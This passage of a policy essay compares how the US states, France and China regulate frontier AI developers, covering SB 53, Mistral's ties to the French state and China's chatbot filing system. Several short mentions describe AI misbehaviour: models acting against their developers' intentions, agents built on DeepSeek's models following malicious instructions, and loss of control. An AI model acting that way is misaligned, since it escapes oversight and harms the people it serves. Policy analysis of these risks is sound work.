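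All three would give officials the power to refuse, which CAISSI lacks, but a shortage of staff at the regulator would affect them differently. Under the MONITOR Act, a developer would have to wait for approval. That protects the public but also puts overworked reviewers under pressure to approve, as deadlines seem to have done at the FDA. Under the FRONTIER Act, officials would have to identify a dangerous model and act against it, so a shortage would tend to favour the developer.

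The SAFE AI Act would probably need the most people, since the government would have to keep evaluators at every covered company as well as at headquarters. Most of its measures would not start for 18 months, which should be long enough to hire a team if Congress provides the money promptly, given how quickly the British institute recruited its first researchers. But by then, models might be far more capable than those Congress had in mind.

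Staff shortages are only part of what went wrong in June, and a regulator with a clear power to block models could also abuse it. Binding standards would help prevent this, because a company could show a court that its model met them. The FRONTIER Act lacks such standards, which gives officials more room to decide case by case. Anthropic's leaked draft, by contrast, left every blocking decision to a judge. A middle course would let officials suspend a model for a few days on their own authority if they gave written reasons and a judge reviewed any extension.

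All three proposals would put the regulator in the department that sent the June letter, under a secretary whom the president can dismiss. Congress could reduce the risk by giving the testers fixed terms and requiring them to publish their findings, with dangerous details removed. It would also have to specify when officials may still use export controls against a model. Otherwise an administration that disliked the new procedure could ignore it and send another letter.

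### Whether states can enforce their own laws

None of the federal proposals would override stronger state laws, and California, New York and Illinois have already passed laws on frontier AI. State officials have no access to classified intelligence and no testing centre like CAISI. But they may not need such a centre to enforce rules that mainly require companies to publish and report information.

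California's law, SB 53, has been in force since January 2026. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, and its main duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish and follow a safety framework, and report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. A lawyer doesn't need AI expertise to establish whether a company published its framework or missed a deadline.

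It is harder to establish whether a company followed its framework. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking the law when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had rated the model a high cybersecurity risk, and the group argued that under OpenAI's framework this rating required extra safeguards against the model acting against its developer's intentions. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that the safeguards were meant only for models that could also work on their own for long periods. To decide who was right, the attorney general's office would need someone who could judge how autonomous the model was. The case also shows that outsiders can do some of the state's monitoring when the law makes companies publish their commitments.

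New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, requires companies to report incidents within 72 hours and creates an office for frontier AI in the Department of Financial Services. The department has supervised banks and insurers for years and charges them for its costs, so it knows how to examine large companies and has an established way to pay for specialists. But it has little experience with AI models and would have to compete with other employers for a small number of experts.

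Illinois has a record of making technology companies pay, although it lacks California's concentration of AI companies and its financial regulator is less prominent than New York's. Illinois's 2008 law on biometric data lets individuals sue, and Facebook settled one such case for $650 million. Private lawsuits work less well for frontier AI, because people rarely know that a laboratory has failed to report an incident, whereas they know that a website has scanned their faces.

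Fines are a weak deterrent. California's maximum penalty for one violation is about a millionth of Anthropic's June valuation of $965 billion. The states can also expect federal opposition, since Trump ordered the Justice Department in December 2025 to create a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. A state attorney general might then need the office's few AI specialists to defend the law rather than enforce it.

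## Whether one government can promote and police AI: France

American AI companies became powerful with little help from Washington, but the French government is trying to build up a French one. Its main hope is Mistral, a Paris company that three researchers founded in 2023. According to FrenchWeb's *MISTRAL veut peser dans l’industrie de l'IA* (2026), President Emmanuel Macron has made Mistral a standard-bearer for French innovation. The government also negotiates the EU rules that Mistral must follow and runs a French institute for testing AI.

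### Engineers who run ministries and companies

The French state has long tied itself to industry through its *grands corps techniques*, small bodies of elite state engineers. The most prestigious, the Corps des mines, admits about twenty people a year, mostly top graduates of the École polytechnique. They begin their careers in government, and many later run state-owned or private companies. Pierre Guillaumat, for example, headed France's atomic energy commission (the CEA), served as armed forces minister, chaired the electricity company EDF and then ran the state oil group that became Elf.

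Japanese officials also took jobs in industry, but usually when they retired. French engineers can leave government much earlier, and some come back. The same people therefore have both of Evans's ingredients: they have passed a very competitive selection, and they have contacts in both government and industry. An official who wants to know whether a reactor design will work can phone a former classmate who builds reactors, but may also find it hard to say no to that classmate. Officials can also learn from this network only what its members know, and in the 1960s the members knew far more about reactors than about selling computers.

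### The Plan Calcul and the nuclear programme

In 1964 the American company General Electric took control of Machines Bull, France's leading computer maker. Around the same time, Washington blocked the export of powerful computers that France wanted for its nuclear weapons programme. The French government responded in 1966 with the Plan Calcul, under which it got several small manufacturers to merge into a national champion, CII, and supported it with research money and government orders. CII never came close to matching IBM, even in France. It joined a European alliance with Siemens and Philips in 1973, but two years later a new French government abandoned the alliance and merged CII with the partly American Honeywell-Bull.

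The nuclear programme began with a defeat for the CEA, which had spent years developing a French type of reactor. EDF thought an American type would produce cheaper electricity, and in 1969 the government agreed. The manufacturer Framatome built the American design under licence. After the oil shock, Prime Minister Pierre Messmer announced in March 1974 that EDF would order 13 large reactors within two years. Nuclear power supplied less than a tenth of France's electricity in 1973 and about three-quarters by 1990.

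| | Nuclear power | Plan Calcul |
|---|---|---|
| Expertise | EDF and the CEA had already built and run reactors | A small government office oversaw CII, whose first large machines used an American licence |
| Customers | One state-owned company that knew exactly what it needed | Thousands of businesses that could buy from IBM, plus public bodies under pressure to buy French |
| Discipline | The government dropped the national design, and EDF's engineers could check Framatome's work | CII could count on public orders even when its computers sold poorly elsewhere |

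Élie Cohen, who studied these projects in *Le Colbertisme « high tech »* (1992), thought they suited industries where the state could be the main customer. Two cases are weak evidence for this, and neither is as clear as it looks in the table. EDF ordered more reactors than the country needed in the 1980s and built up heavy debts. The Plan Calcul created a public computing research institute, now called Inria, where engineers designed an early network that influenced the internet.

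The nuclear programme also had very few well-informed outside critics. Parliament did not vote on the Messmer plan, and the members of the commission that advised the government came largely from EDF, the CEA, the manufacturers and the ministries. They could agree quickly on what to build, but they were poorly placed to question one another about safety.

### A regulator that refused EDF

Nuclear safety regulation began in 1973 as a small service inside the industry ministry that depended on experts at the CEA. The state gradually separated regulation from promotion. In 2002 the experts moved to a new public institute, IRSN, and a 2006 law made the safety authority, ASN, independent of ministers.

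ASN used that independence against a mostly state-owned company. EDF had found faulty welds in its new reactor at Flamanville and proposed to repair eight of the least accessible ones after the reactor started up. In June 2019 ASN insisted on repairs before start-up, and EDF added €1.5 billion to its cost estimate. Every ASN chair since 2006 has belonged to the Corps des mines, so regulators who share a background with industry can still refuse its requests. ASN had legal independence, IRSN's specialists and a definite technical standard to enforce.

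Macron announced a new generation of reactors in February 2022, and a year later the government proposed merging ASN with IRSN. The National Assembly rejected the merger in 2023, but Parliament passed it in 2024, and the combined authority, ASNR, opened on 1 January 2025. Ministers said a single body would use scarce experts better and decide faster. Many of IRSN's staff feared that experts would come under pressure to agree with the colleagues who made the decisions.

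The merger is not necessarily a mistake, since the FDA also keeps its experts and its power to refuse approval in one agency. The law requires ASNR to distinguish expert assessment from decision-making. But because the government was in a hurry to build reactors, the public has lost a separate institution whose advice it could compare with the regulator's decision.

### What the state does for Mistral

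*La stratégie nationale pour l’intelligence artificielle* (2025), a report by France's national audit court, the Cour des comptes, describes how the government's AI coordinator met the main people in generative AI, often before they had founded a company or chosen to base it in France. This is what Evans called midwifery. But Mistral's founders came from Google DeepMind and Meta rather than from ministries, and no public body knew as much about large models as EDF had known about reactors.

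Bpifrance, the public investment bank, was among Mistral's first shareholders. In 2024 a government commission on AI recommended a €10 billion investment fund. The commission's members included Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, and Cédric O, a former minister who had helped found the company. The Cour des comptes reports that the government did not adopt the proposal, but that Bpifrance will invest the same amount in French AI by 2029. That money is for the whole sector, and Mistral is an obvious candidate for some of it.

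The state was slower to become a customer. In November 2025 the audit court complained that France had used public purchasing very little compared with other countries. Two months later, the armed forces ministry announced a framework agreement with Mistral. In June 2026 Prime Minister Sébastien Lecornu promised a common AI assistant for about a million state employees and €655 million more for AI (Xinhua, *Le gouvernement français annonce 655 millions d'euros supplémentaires pour l'IA*, 2026). *ChatGPT interdit aux fonctionnaires* (Imperatrice, 2026) reported that the state was also barring its employees from tools such as ChatGPT and requiring them to use a French model. An earlier trial of the assistant had used Mistral's models.

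Lecornu said that France could not accept new strategic dependencies in digital technology. Four days earlier, Washington had made Anthropic cut off its foreign users, so the worry was as reasonable as it had been in 1966. But a government that fears dependence still has to work out which company to support and when to stop supporting it.

The state has also promised more than it has spent. The audit court found that by June 2025 it had used only 35 per cent of the €1.1 billion it had planned to spend on AI from 2023 to 2025. Boero (2026), in *Tous les politiques aiment parler d'IA*, noted that Lecornu's €655 million did not clearly appear in the 2027 budget bill.

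Since September the government has concentrated on purchasing and use. Two ministers signed a pact with industry associations to speed up the use of French technology in government, according to numerique.gouv.fr's *Pacte Numérique et IA*. A decree of 26 November turns the government's digital directorate into an authority called Ariane from January 2027. SFEIR's *Ariane succède à la DINUM et pourra imposer ses outils* (2026) explains that Ariane's main power is to make ministries use its digital tools unless they obtain a temporary, reasoned exemption, although its full name suggests an AI regulator. If those tools run on Mistral's models, Mistral will have captive customers, as CII did.

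Mistral depends on the state much less than CII did, however. In September it raised €3 billion at a valuation of more than €21 billion, according to Mistral AI's *Making sovereign, open-weight AI the technology frontier*. Samsung led the round, and Boero's *Mistral AI est-elle encore une entreprise française ?* (2026) examines the American, Asian and Gulf investors behind the "French champion". Microsoft has agreed to use some of Mistral's European computing capacity in a deal worth several billion dollars, according to La Clé Publique's *Mistral lève 3 milliards pour sa capacité de calcul européenne* (2026). These outside customers and investors impose some discipline that CII lacked. They also weaken the government's leverage, because Mistral could manage without Bpifrance's support if a minister threatened to withdraw it.

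### The 2023 dispute over foundation models

Cédric O was France's digital minister until May 2022. The French authority that vets former ministers' new jobs stopped him from joining the board of the IT company Atos later that year. Such rules were harder to apply to Mistral because it had not existed while he was in office. According to French press reports, he paid less than €200 for founder's shares that were worth about €23 million on paper by the end of 2023.

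By then, the EU was finishing its AI Act. The European Parliament wanted binding rules for foundation models, and in October negotiators were moving toward a tiered system with the strictest duties for the most capable ones. Taylor Wessing's *AI Act at risk* (2023) describes how the talks broke down on 9 November. At a technical meeting of the Council, which represents national governments, France, Germany and Italy opposed any regulation of foundation models. Parliament's representatives reportedly ended the meeting two hours early.

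In a joint paper on 18 November, the three governments argued that the risks lay in how people applied AI rather than in the technology itself. Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on AI* summarises their alternative as "mandatory self-regulation" through a code of conduct. Developers would publish information about each model, including its intended uses and the results of bias studies, and a European body would write guidelines. Companies would face sanctions only if they repeatedly broke the code.

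O meanwhile warned that the Act could kill Mistral. ITPro's *France, Germany, and Italy align themselves on AI regulation* reports that he argued European start-ups lacked the resources to comply with rules on developing foundation models.

France and its allies lost on the main point. The deal of 8 December kept binding duties for general-purpose models and stricter ones for those with systemic risk. But many open models got lighter duties, which suited Mistral, and developers could follow a code of practice as one way to meet the legal requirements. France refused to accept the text until February 2024.

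### Industrial strategy or capture

Taylor Wessing attributes the three governments' change of position to pressure from national AI companies, particularly Mistral and Germany's Aleph Alpha. The timing is consistent with this explanation. France proposed bringing general-purpose AI under the Act in May 2022, when it chaired the Council and O was in his last days as minister. Eighteen months later it opposed such rules, and O, by then a former minister, had a large personal stake in the outcome. Weeks after France accepted the Act, Mistral announced a partnership with Microsoft, which annoyed members of the European Parliament who had heard that lighter rules would help Europe compete with American companies.

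However, ChatGPT had also appeared between those two dates. A government that saw a chance of having its own leading AI company might have changed its mind without any lobbying. Macron argued openly that Europe should not regulate technologies it no longer produced. Italy took the same position as France although it had no AI company as prominent as Mistral, which is hard to explain by Mistral's influence alone.

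Internal documents would help to settle this. A government with its own strategy should have estimated what the proposed rules would cost and weighed that against the risks of the models. Files containing only the companies' estimates would look more like capture. Cases in which Mistral's interests clearly differed from France's would be even better evidence, because they would show whether officials ever attached a condition Mistral disliked to public money or supported a rule it opposed.

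O's warning can be partly checked against what happened. Mistral survived the Act and in July 2025 signed the whole code of practice for general-purpose models, so the final rules were bearable, although Parliament's stricter version might not have been. A government that had learned from this would treat the next such warning more sceptically. Also in July, Mensch joined other executives in asking for a two-year pause in the Act's main obligations, and in November France and Germany called for a one-year delay to its rules for high-risk systems. That delay would help thousands of companies, so the call for it is weak evidence of Mistral's influence in particular.

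One negotiation is too little evidence to establish capture, and McCarty's idea of expertise rents may explain the episode better. In 2023 France had no institute for testing frontier models, so officials had little way to check what the rules would cost or how dangerous the models were. They could have sincerely pursued an industrial strategy while relying on information from the company that stood to gain most from it.

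### What INESIA can and cannot do

France now has a testing institute, the National Institute for AI Evaluation and Security (INESIA), which opened on 31 January 2025. LNE (2025), the national testing laboratory, lists the institute's four members:

- ANSSI, the cybersecurity agency;
- Inria, the research institute that came out of the Plan Calcul;
- LNE itself, which had carried out more than 1,500 evaluations of AI systems;
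- PEReN, a government team that gives digital regulators technical help.

INESIA's tasks are to evaluate how reliable models are, work on the security of advanced models and support regulation. It is a partnership rather than a separate legal body. Rimon Law's *The AI Race* notes that it exists to bring existing expertise together, not to regulate. INESIA cannot make a developer hand over a model or delay a release.

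It also started without money. The Cour des comptes found that the government had planned to spend €36 million on AI evaluation and security, but by 30 June 2025 had not committed or paid any of it, or chosen a body to manage it. The British institute could spend about that much in six months. More funding has come through Inria, one of the members, which launched a €13.5 million research programme on evaluating AI in September 2026, according to LaLIST's *Lancement du programme Évaluation de l’IA* (2026).

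INESIA has taken part in joint tests with other countries' institutes, including a 2025 exercise on AI agents. It does not appear to have published anything like the British institute's reports on named frontier models. LNE has long and valuable experience, but mostly in language processing, image processing and robotics, and testing models that can break into company networks requires different skills.

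The lack of legal powers may make developers more willing to share unreleased models with the institute. Germany set up a similar institute in 2026, initially using staff from its cybersecurity and network regulators. In *Germany Establishes an AI Safety and Security Institute*, Pralle, Frei and colleagues (2026) call for a clear separation between testing and enforcement, warning that developers may not share unreleased models with the German institute if they think regulators could use the information against them.

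INESIA has a different problem, because one of the two departments that lead it, the economy ministry's Directorate General for Enterprise, also steers some of the state's funding for generative AI. The other, the secretariat for defence and national security, has more reason to want to know about a model's flaws. If the two disagreed about a Mistral model, outsiders would probably never know. *Pour une Autorité française de l'IA*, published by the think tank Institut Montaigne, had called for a more ambitious body whose main job would be rigorous evaluation of the most advanced models.

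### Whether Brussels is far enough away

The European Commission, acting through its AI Office, decides whether Mistral's frontier models comply with the AI Act; the French government does not. This arrangement protects individual decisions from French interests fairly well. A French minister cannot order the AI Office to drop an investigation, and officials in Brussels have no particular reason to care whether Europe's leading AI company is French.

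But officials in Brussels may care that Mistral is European. The Commission promotes AI too, and according to the Cour des comptes it plans a €20 billion fund to build enormous computing centres. If Mistral is the only European company near the frontier, an official in Brussels who restricts its models will face some of the same pressure as an official in Paris. France can also still lobby over the rules, as it did in 2023 and again over the delay to the high-risk rules, and its seat on the Council gives it much more influence than any single company has.

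Moving enforcement to Brussels therefore makes it harder for a government to obtain a favour for one company, but does much less to stop it from weakening a rule for everyone. Lobbying to weaken a rule is at least easier to see. The 2023 paper leaked almost immediately, and Parliament could argue against it, whereas a private call from one French official to another might have left no trace.

The Commission has not yet penalised any frontier developer, so nobody knows how it would treat a European champion. When the AI Office needs outside experts to test a model, INESIA's members are natural candidates because supporting regulation is part of their job. But one of the departments that lead INESIA wants Mistral to succeed, so the AI Office should decide in advance to use experts from another country for Mistral's models.

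## Whether political control over firms amounts to autonomy: China

Political control over firms is not enough for autonomy in Evans's sense, which also requires officials to form their own judgement. People usually describe China as the opposite of France, where officials may have listened too closely to one AI company. In this description, the Chinese state gives orders and AI companies carry them out, so regulators should have no trouble refusing a firm. Even then, an official who can stop any model may not know which one to stop. The description is also incomplete, because local officials want investment and technical success from the companies they oversee.

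### What the state owns

In *Unpacking the State-Private Nexus in China's AI Development Path*, Cheng and Lim (2025) tested the common belief by studying the state as an investor, regulator and purchaser. They read company constitutions, annual reports, procurement contracts and policy documents, and spoke to a few people in the industry. To measure ownership, they took the 15 companies that the science ministry named AI national champions between 2017 and 2019 and worked out the state's share of each in December 2024.

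| Company | State's share |
|---|---|
| Hikvision (video surveillance) | 41.6% |
| Yitu (facial recognition) | 23.72% |
| Ping An (finance) | 13.43% |
| iFlytek (voice recognition) | 13.25% |
| Qihoo 360 (internet security) | 0.56% |
| The other ten, including Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, Huawei and Tencent | 0% |

The average is 6.17 per cent, or 3.6 per cent without Hikvision. Cheng and Lim conclude that the state is usually not a controlling shareholder. However, a footnote lists the borderline cases, iFlytek and Ping An, as under state-backed control, while the main text calls the state a non-controlling shareholder in both. A bigger limitation is that the ministry chose these companies before ChatGPT existed, and they do not include DeepSeek, Zhipu or Moonshot, which make some of China's most capable models.

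Yitu's contract with a railway police bureau required the company to hand over its source code, return all data and delete its own copies. In Sichuan, Huawei risked a penalty of 30 per cent of a cloud contract's value if it kept government data. Economists had found that AI firms with police contracts went on to innovate more, even in commercial products, and thought access to surveillance data explained it. The contracts count against this popular explanation. Cheng and Lim think customised work and public money explain the extra innovation better, though they do not rule out informal sharing of data. The contracts at least show that Chinese officials can impose detailed conditions on a firm when they know what they want.

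### Influence without ownership

The state has several ways to influence companies it does not own. One is the special management share, often called a golden share, which is typically a stake of about 1 per cent with unusual rights, such as a veto over investments or senior appointments. The Communist Party proposed these shares in 2013 for state media companies. A fund controlled by the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, has since bought small stakes in subsidiaries of Alibaba and Tencent. Such stakes matter for their rights, since the money involved is trivial, which makes them almost the reverse of the 5 per cent stake in OpenAI that the company offered Washington. Ordinary minority stakes can also bring influence. China Mobile, a state-owned telecoms company with a minority stake in iFlytek, has a nominee on the iFlytek committee that advises on major investments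 and research.

Party cells within firms are another channel of political control. Wu reports in *Techno-Federalism* that more than 92 per cent of large Chinese companies, including every major technology firm, had a party cell by 2023, and that these cells supervise board decisions. The figure measures how widespread the cells are, not how often they change a decision. Wu regards much of China's apparent centralisation as "aspirational and rhetorical".

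Company founders also use their political positions to lobby. Robin Li, whose company Baidu runs driverless taxis, used a seat on a national advisory body to propose rules that would speed up their commercial use. Pony Ma of Tencent submitted more than 50 proposals as a member of the national legislature. Cheng and Lim cite a study of China's 100 largest private companies in which all but five founders or controllers had formal ties to the party-state. These ties help officials monitor the companies, but they also give the companies a way to raise their concerns with officials.

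Officials can also restrict where people and technology go. The Wall Street Journal reported in March 2025 that authorities had advised leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid visiting the United States. The Information reported the same month that some DeepSeek employees had handed in their passports. In January 2026 the Commerce Ministry said it would investigate whether Meta's purchase of Manus, an AI company that had moved from China to Singapore, complied with Chinese export and investment rules.

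The ministry then turned to the models themselves. Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China's AI Export Controls* describes closed-door talks from June 2026 with companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu about restricting foreign access. The options ranged from light registration to keeping the most capable future models in China. The Sinica Podcast, discussing Financial Times reports, said that officials had also considered stopping foreign factories from making chips designed by Chinese companies. New export controls followed by late October, but Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation, wrote in *AI Safety in China* that they would not end the release of open-weight models, which anyone can download.

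The government consulted the firms before restricting them, as many governments would. Its powers are considerable, but officials can use most of them without knowing whether a model is safe.

### How a chatbot gets permission to launch

The CAC's filing system does require officials to examine models. In *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, Bit Wise reconstructed the procedure from official documents and 2024 interviews with Chinese lawyers who had guided companies through it.

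1. The company registers its algorithm under rules that officials first wrote for recommendation systems. This is largely a formality.
2. If the public will use the service, the company usually has to make a much fuller filing. It submits a safety self-assessment, its user agreement, its rules for labelling training data, a list of blocked keywords and a set of test questions.
3. The company gives provincial cyberspace officials test accounts so that they can try the model before launch. Some lawyers said that outside agencies did this testing for the CAC.
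4. If the officials dislike the answers, the company adjusts the model and they test it again, sometimes over several rounds.
5. Once the CAC accepts the filing, the service can launch. The company must show users which model it runs on and the filing number, and officials stay in contact with the company.

The lawyers disagreed on some points, including whether provincial offices tested models themselves or just forwarded the documents, and said the procedure kept changing. An app that merely calls a model the CAC has already accepted needs only a simpler registration with a local office.

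Experts disagree about whether this is a licence. The legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang cites lawyers who say many firms now only have to register their safety assessments. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy, thinks officials turned registration into something like a licence by withholding acceptance until they were satisfied. The evidence in Bit Wise fits Sheehan's view better for public chatbots, since officials can keep one offline until its developer changes it. A slow regulator therefore delays a model's release, whereas in the EU the model could already go on sale.

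The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) had accepted 1,245 services by 31 October 2026, up from 190 in August 2024, according to its *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). It accepted 133 in September and October alone, more than two a day. Local offices had registered another 955 apps. In 2024 a lawyer told Bit Wise that the CAC was struggling to keep up and was considering testing only the riskier models thoroughly. Since then it may have found more testers or begun testing each model less carefully.

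### Companies help to write the test

The detailed requirements come from a national standard, the Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), which took effect on 1 November 2025. It lists 41 drafting organisations, 23 of which are companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, Huawei Cloud and MiniMax. The others include universities, state laboratories and a research institute of the police ministry.

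The standard tells a company what to prepare for its safety assessment.

| Test material | Minimum number | How often to update it |
|---|---|---|
| Keywords that signal forbidden content | 10,000 | Weekly |
| Questions that might draw out harmful answers | 2,000 | Monthly |
| Questions the model must refuse | 500 | Monthly |
| Questions the model must not refuse | 500 | Monthly |

The last group includes questions about China's political system, history and culture. A model that refuses everything sensitive would therefore fail, so a company has to teach its model which answers officials will accept. At least 90 per cent of sampled answers must be free of 31 listed risks, including incitement to subvert state power, age discrimination and the disclosure of trade secrets.

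Developers had an interest in where the drafters set that pass mark, and outsiders cannot see who proposed it. They probably had much less say over the list of political risks, because the Party decides what people in China may say in public. Georgetown University's CSET, which translated the Standardization Administration of China's text, is also unsure how far officials can enforce the stricter parts when competing companies update their models so quickly.

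### Political content and catastrophic risk

The 31 risks do not include a model helping someone make a biological weapon or hack into a network, or escaping its developer's control. The 90 per cent pass mark would make little sense for such dangers anyway, because a failure rate of one in ten may be tolerable for embarrassing answers but not for usable weapons instructions.

The Washington think tank CNAS (2026) concluded that Chinese systems were moving closer to the Party's ideology with every new model. It also reported that agents built on DeepSeek's models were 12 times more likely than American ones to follow malicious instructions. CNAS writes for American policymakers who see China as a rival, so its choice of comparisons may not be neutral. But the findings are what one would expect if Chinese companies faced detailed demands about political content and much vaguer ones about misuse.

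Chinese officials have recently paid more attention to catastrophic risk. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* describes the country's first AI safety framework as more like a "declaration". The standards committee, TC260, published new versions of it in September 2025 and September 2026. Sheehan and Singer's *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (2025) found growing concern in a standards roadmap about loss of control and the abuse of open-source models. In July 2026 President Xi Jinping spoke publicly about loss of control over AI, his first known reference to that specific risk, according to DigiChina's *Forum*. It was still unclear whether he meant what AI safety researchers usually mean by the term.

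New institutions have followed, combining state and outside expertise. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26* reports that TC260 set up an AI safety working group in 2026. Its chair runs the Shanghai AI Lab, which both develops models and studies their safety, and its four vice-chairs come from government-linked security and research bodies. CAICT, a state research institute, has added frontier risks to its safety benchmark. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* explains that companies can register for CAICT's tests, and that CAICT then issues certificates and publishes results. Companies that expect poor results can presumably choose not to register.

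China also has a counterpart to the British AI Security Institute, at least in name. The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) began in February 2025, but the Carnegie Endowment (2025) noted how little anyone had reported about it. Its Chinese name describes a research network. According to Concordia AI's *Special Edition*, it hosted the first plenary session on AI safety at China's main AI conference, but hosting a session is different from testing an unreleased model. Concordia AI created the first platform in China to track catastrophic risks. *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring* describes how the platform monitors 15 Chinese and foreign developers for risks from hacking, biology, chemistry and loss of control.

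None of these tests appears to be a condition of release. When China revised its Cybersecurity Law in October 2025, it added an article on AI that commits the state to supporting research and improving risk monitoring. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23* points out that the article sits in a chapter about what the state will do, rather than among the duties of companies.

In August 2026, Zhipu (Z.ai abroad) announced GLM-5.3, a model with strong hacking abilities, but delayed releasing its weights because of the cybersecurity risk, as *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reported. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), the company admitted it could not control how people modified the model once the weights were public. The CAC's filing system covers services for the public in China, so it offers little protection against someone who downloads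 the weights abroad. The delay was sensible, but outsiders do not know whether the company chose it or officials asked for it.

Restricting open weights would also have drawbacks. Hugging Face said it had used an earlier GLM model to investigate the July break-in because safeguards on American models prevented it from using them for that work. Beijing also presents open models as a benefit to poorer countries. Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing signals tiered governance of open weight models* suggests that Beijing may compromise by treating models differently according to their risk. That would require officials to measure the risk, which they have shown the least ability to do.

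### Why local governments are lenient

Cheng and Lim found that local governments secure compliance with national goals largely through financial support. Shenzhen, for example, set aside up to 500 million yuan (about $69 million) a year for developing and training models, and another 200 million yuan to encourage their use. Guizhou, a poorer province with a cool climate and plenty of hydropower, attracted data centres with cheap electricity and land.

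This resembles the reciprocity that Amsden described in Korea, except that Chinese cities compete for the firms. A company that dislikes one city's conditions can threaten to expand in another. Local officials cannot easily accept that loss, because their superiors judge them against targets for growth and technology. Wu adds that these superiors check whether officials reach a target but give little attention to how they do it. An official who attracts a famous AI company by overlooking a rule may therefore earn a promotion.

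In 2022 Wuhan let Baidu run driverless taxis on public roads, although China had no national law on who was liable if one crashed. More than 400 were operating by 2024, when one hit a pedestrian and raised new questions about safety and insurance. Shenzhen let the delivery company Meituan start commercial drone trials in 2021, two years before the national aviation regulator approved them. Local leniency can be a reasonable way to learn about a new technology, and Beijing often copies experiments that work. But the city government running the experiment also wants it to succeed, so it is a poor judge of the risks.

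Wu compares this arrangement with American federalism. In both countries, companies play governments off against one another and increasingly help regulate themselves. But American states have their own constitutional powers and can adapt their laws to local business, while Chinese localities must put political priorities such as social stability first, and the Party's leaders can suspend, change or spread any local experiment. In Wu's view, Beijing has always had the authority to control local governments but has often lacked the capacity to do so.

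The comparison is imperfect for frontier AI, because California and New York have used their freedom to pass stricter rules than Washington's, while the Chinese examples mostly involve looser ones. Local leniency should also matter less for chatbots than for taxis, because each chatbot filing needs the national regulator's acceptance. But if provincial offices do the first tests, as some lawyers in Bit Wise said, a province with a promising AI company has a reason to send that company's model on quickly.

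### Favours between officials and firms

In *China's Gilded Age* (2020), the political scientist Yuen Yuen Ang explains why such closeness can coexist with rapid growth. Ang distinguishes corruption that works like theft, such as embezzlement, from "access money", the rewards that businesspeople give powerful officials in return for valuable privileges such as contracts or cheap land. Theft discourages investment, but access money can encourage it because the official gains when the favoured business grows. Ang compares access money to steroids, which build muscle quickly but have serious side effects that may appear only later.

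Cheng and Lim cite evidence that Chinese firms deliberately cultivate officials. A study of 6,541 annual company records from 2007 to 2018 found that spending on entertainment and donations rose when local leaders changed. Firms also hire retired officials or sponsor events that make serving officials look good. This evidence covers companies in general and does not show that any AI developer bought a lenient safety test. But Ang's argument is a reason not to treat China's success in AI as proof that its regulators are independent of firms.

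### Who can correct the regulator

The Chinese state can discipline large companies. In November 2020 regulators halted the stock market listing of Ant, Alibaba's financial affiliate, days after Alibaba's co-founder Jack Ma publicly criticised them. Five months later they fined Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan ($2.8 billion) for abusing its market power. There were good arguments for both decisions, since Ant was lending on a huge scale and Alibaba restricted its merchants. But as with the American order against Anthropic in June 2026, outsiders could not tell how far officials were responding to danger rather than defiance.

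A Chinese company has much less chance of finding out in court. Wu explains that local governments control judges' pay, court budgets and appointments, while party groups inside the courts oversee promotions. This weakens legal protection against companies as well as against the state. Wu cites Zhang's finding that the internet court in Hangzhou, Alibaba's home city, handled about 94 per cent of China's e-commerce cases between 2019 and 2021 and held Alibaba's shopping platform Taobao liable in only 1 per cent of them. Some of those claims may have been weak, but a court that depends on the city for its budget would find it hard to rule against the city's most important company.

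Journalists and campaigners cannot fill the gap, because the Party supervises the news media and independent groups need official permission to operate. Outside experts have some freedom to criticize, and Concordia AI, for example, publishes critical findings about Chinese models. But they cannot sue the CAC or force it to explain why it accepted a model, and their work is safest on subjects the leadership already wants to discuss.

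Much of the evidence needed to judge the CAC is secret. The CAC publishes the filings it accepts but not the ones it sends back, and companies rarely complain in public. Outsiders cannot see which questions officials ask a model, whether they privately test for hacking or weapons capabilities, or how often a golden share changes a company's decision. A skilled regulator that makes developers fix serious faults before launch would produce the same public list of approvals as one that checks only for political offences. A public record of refusals, like the one Niu recommends for safety reviewers, would help people distinguish between the two, even without the companies' names.
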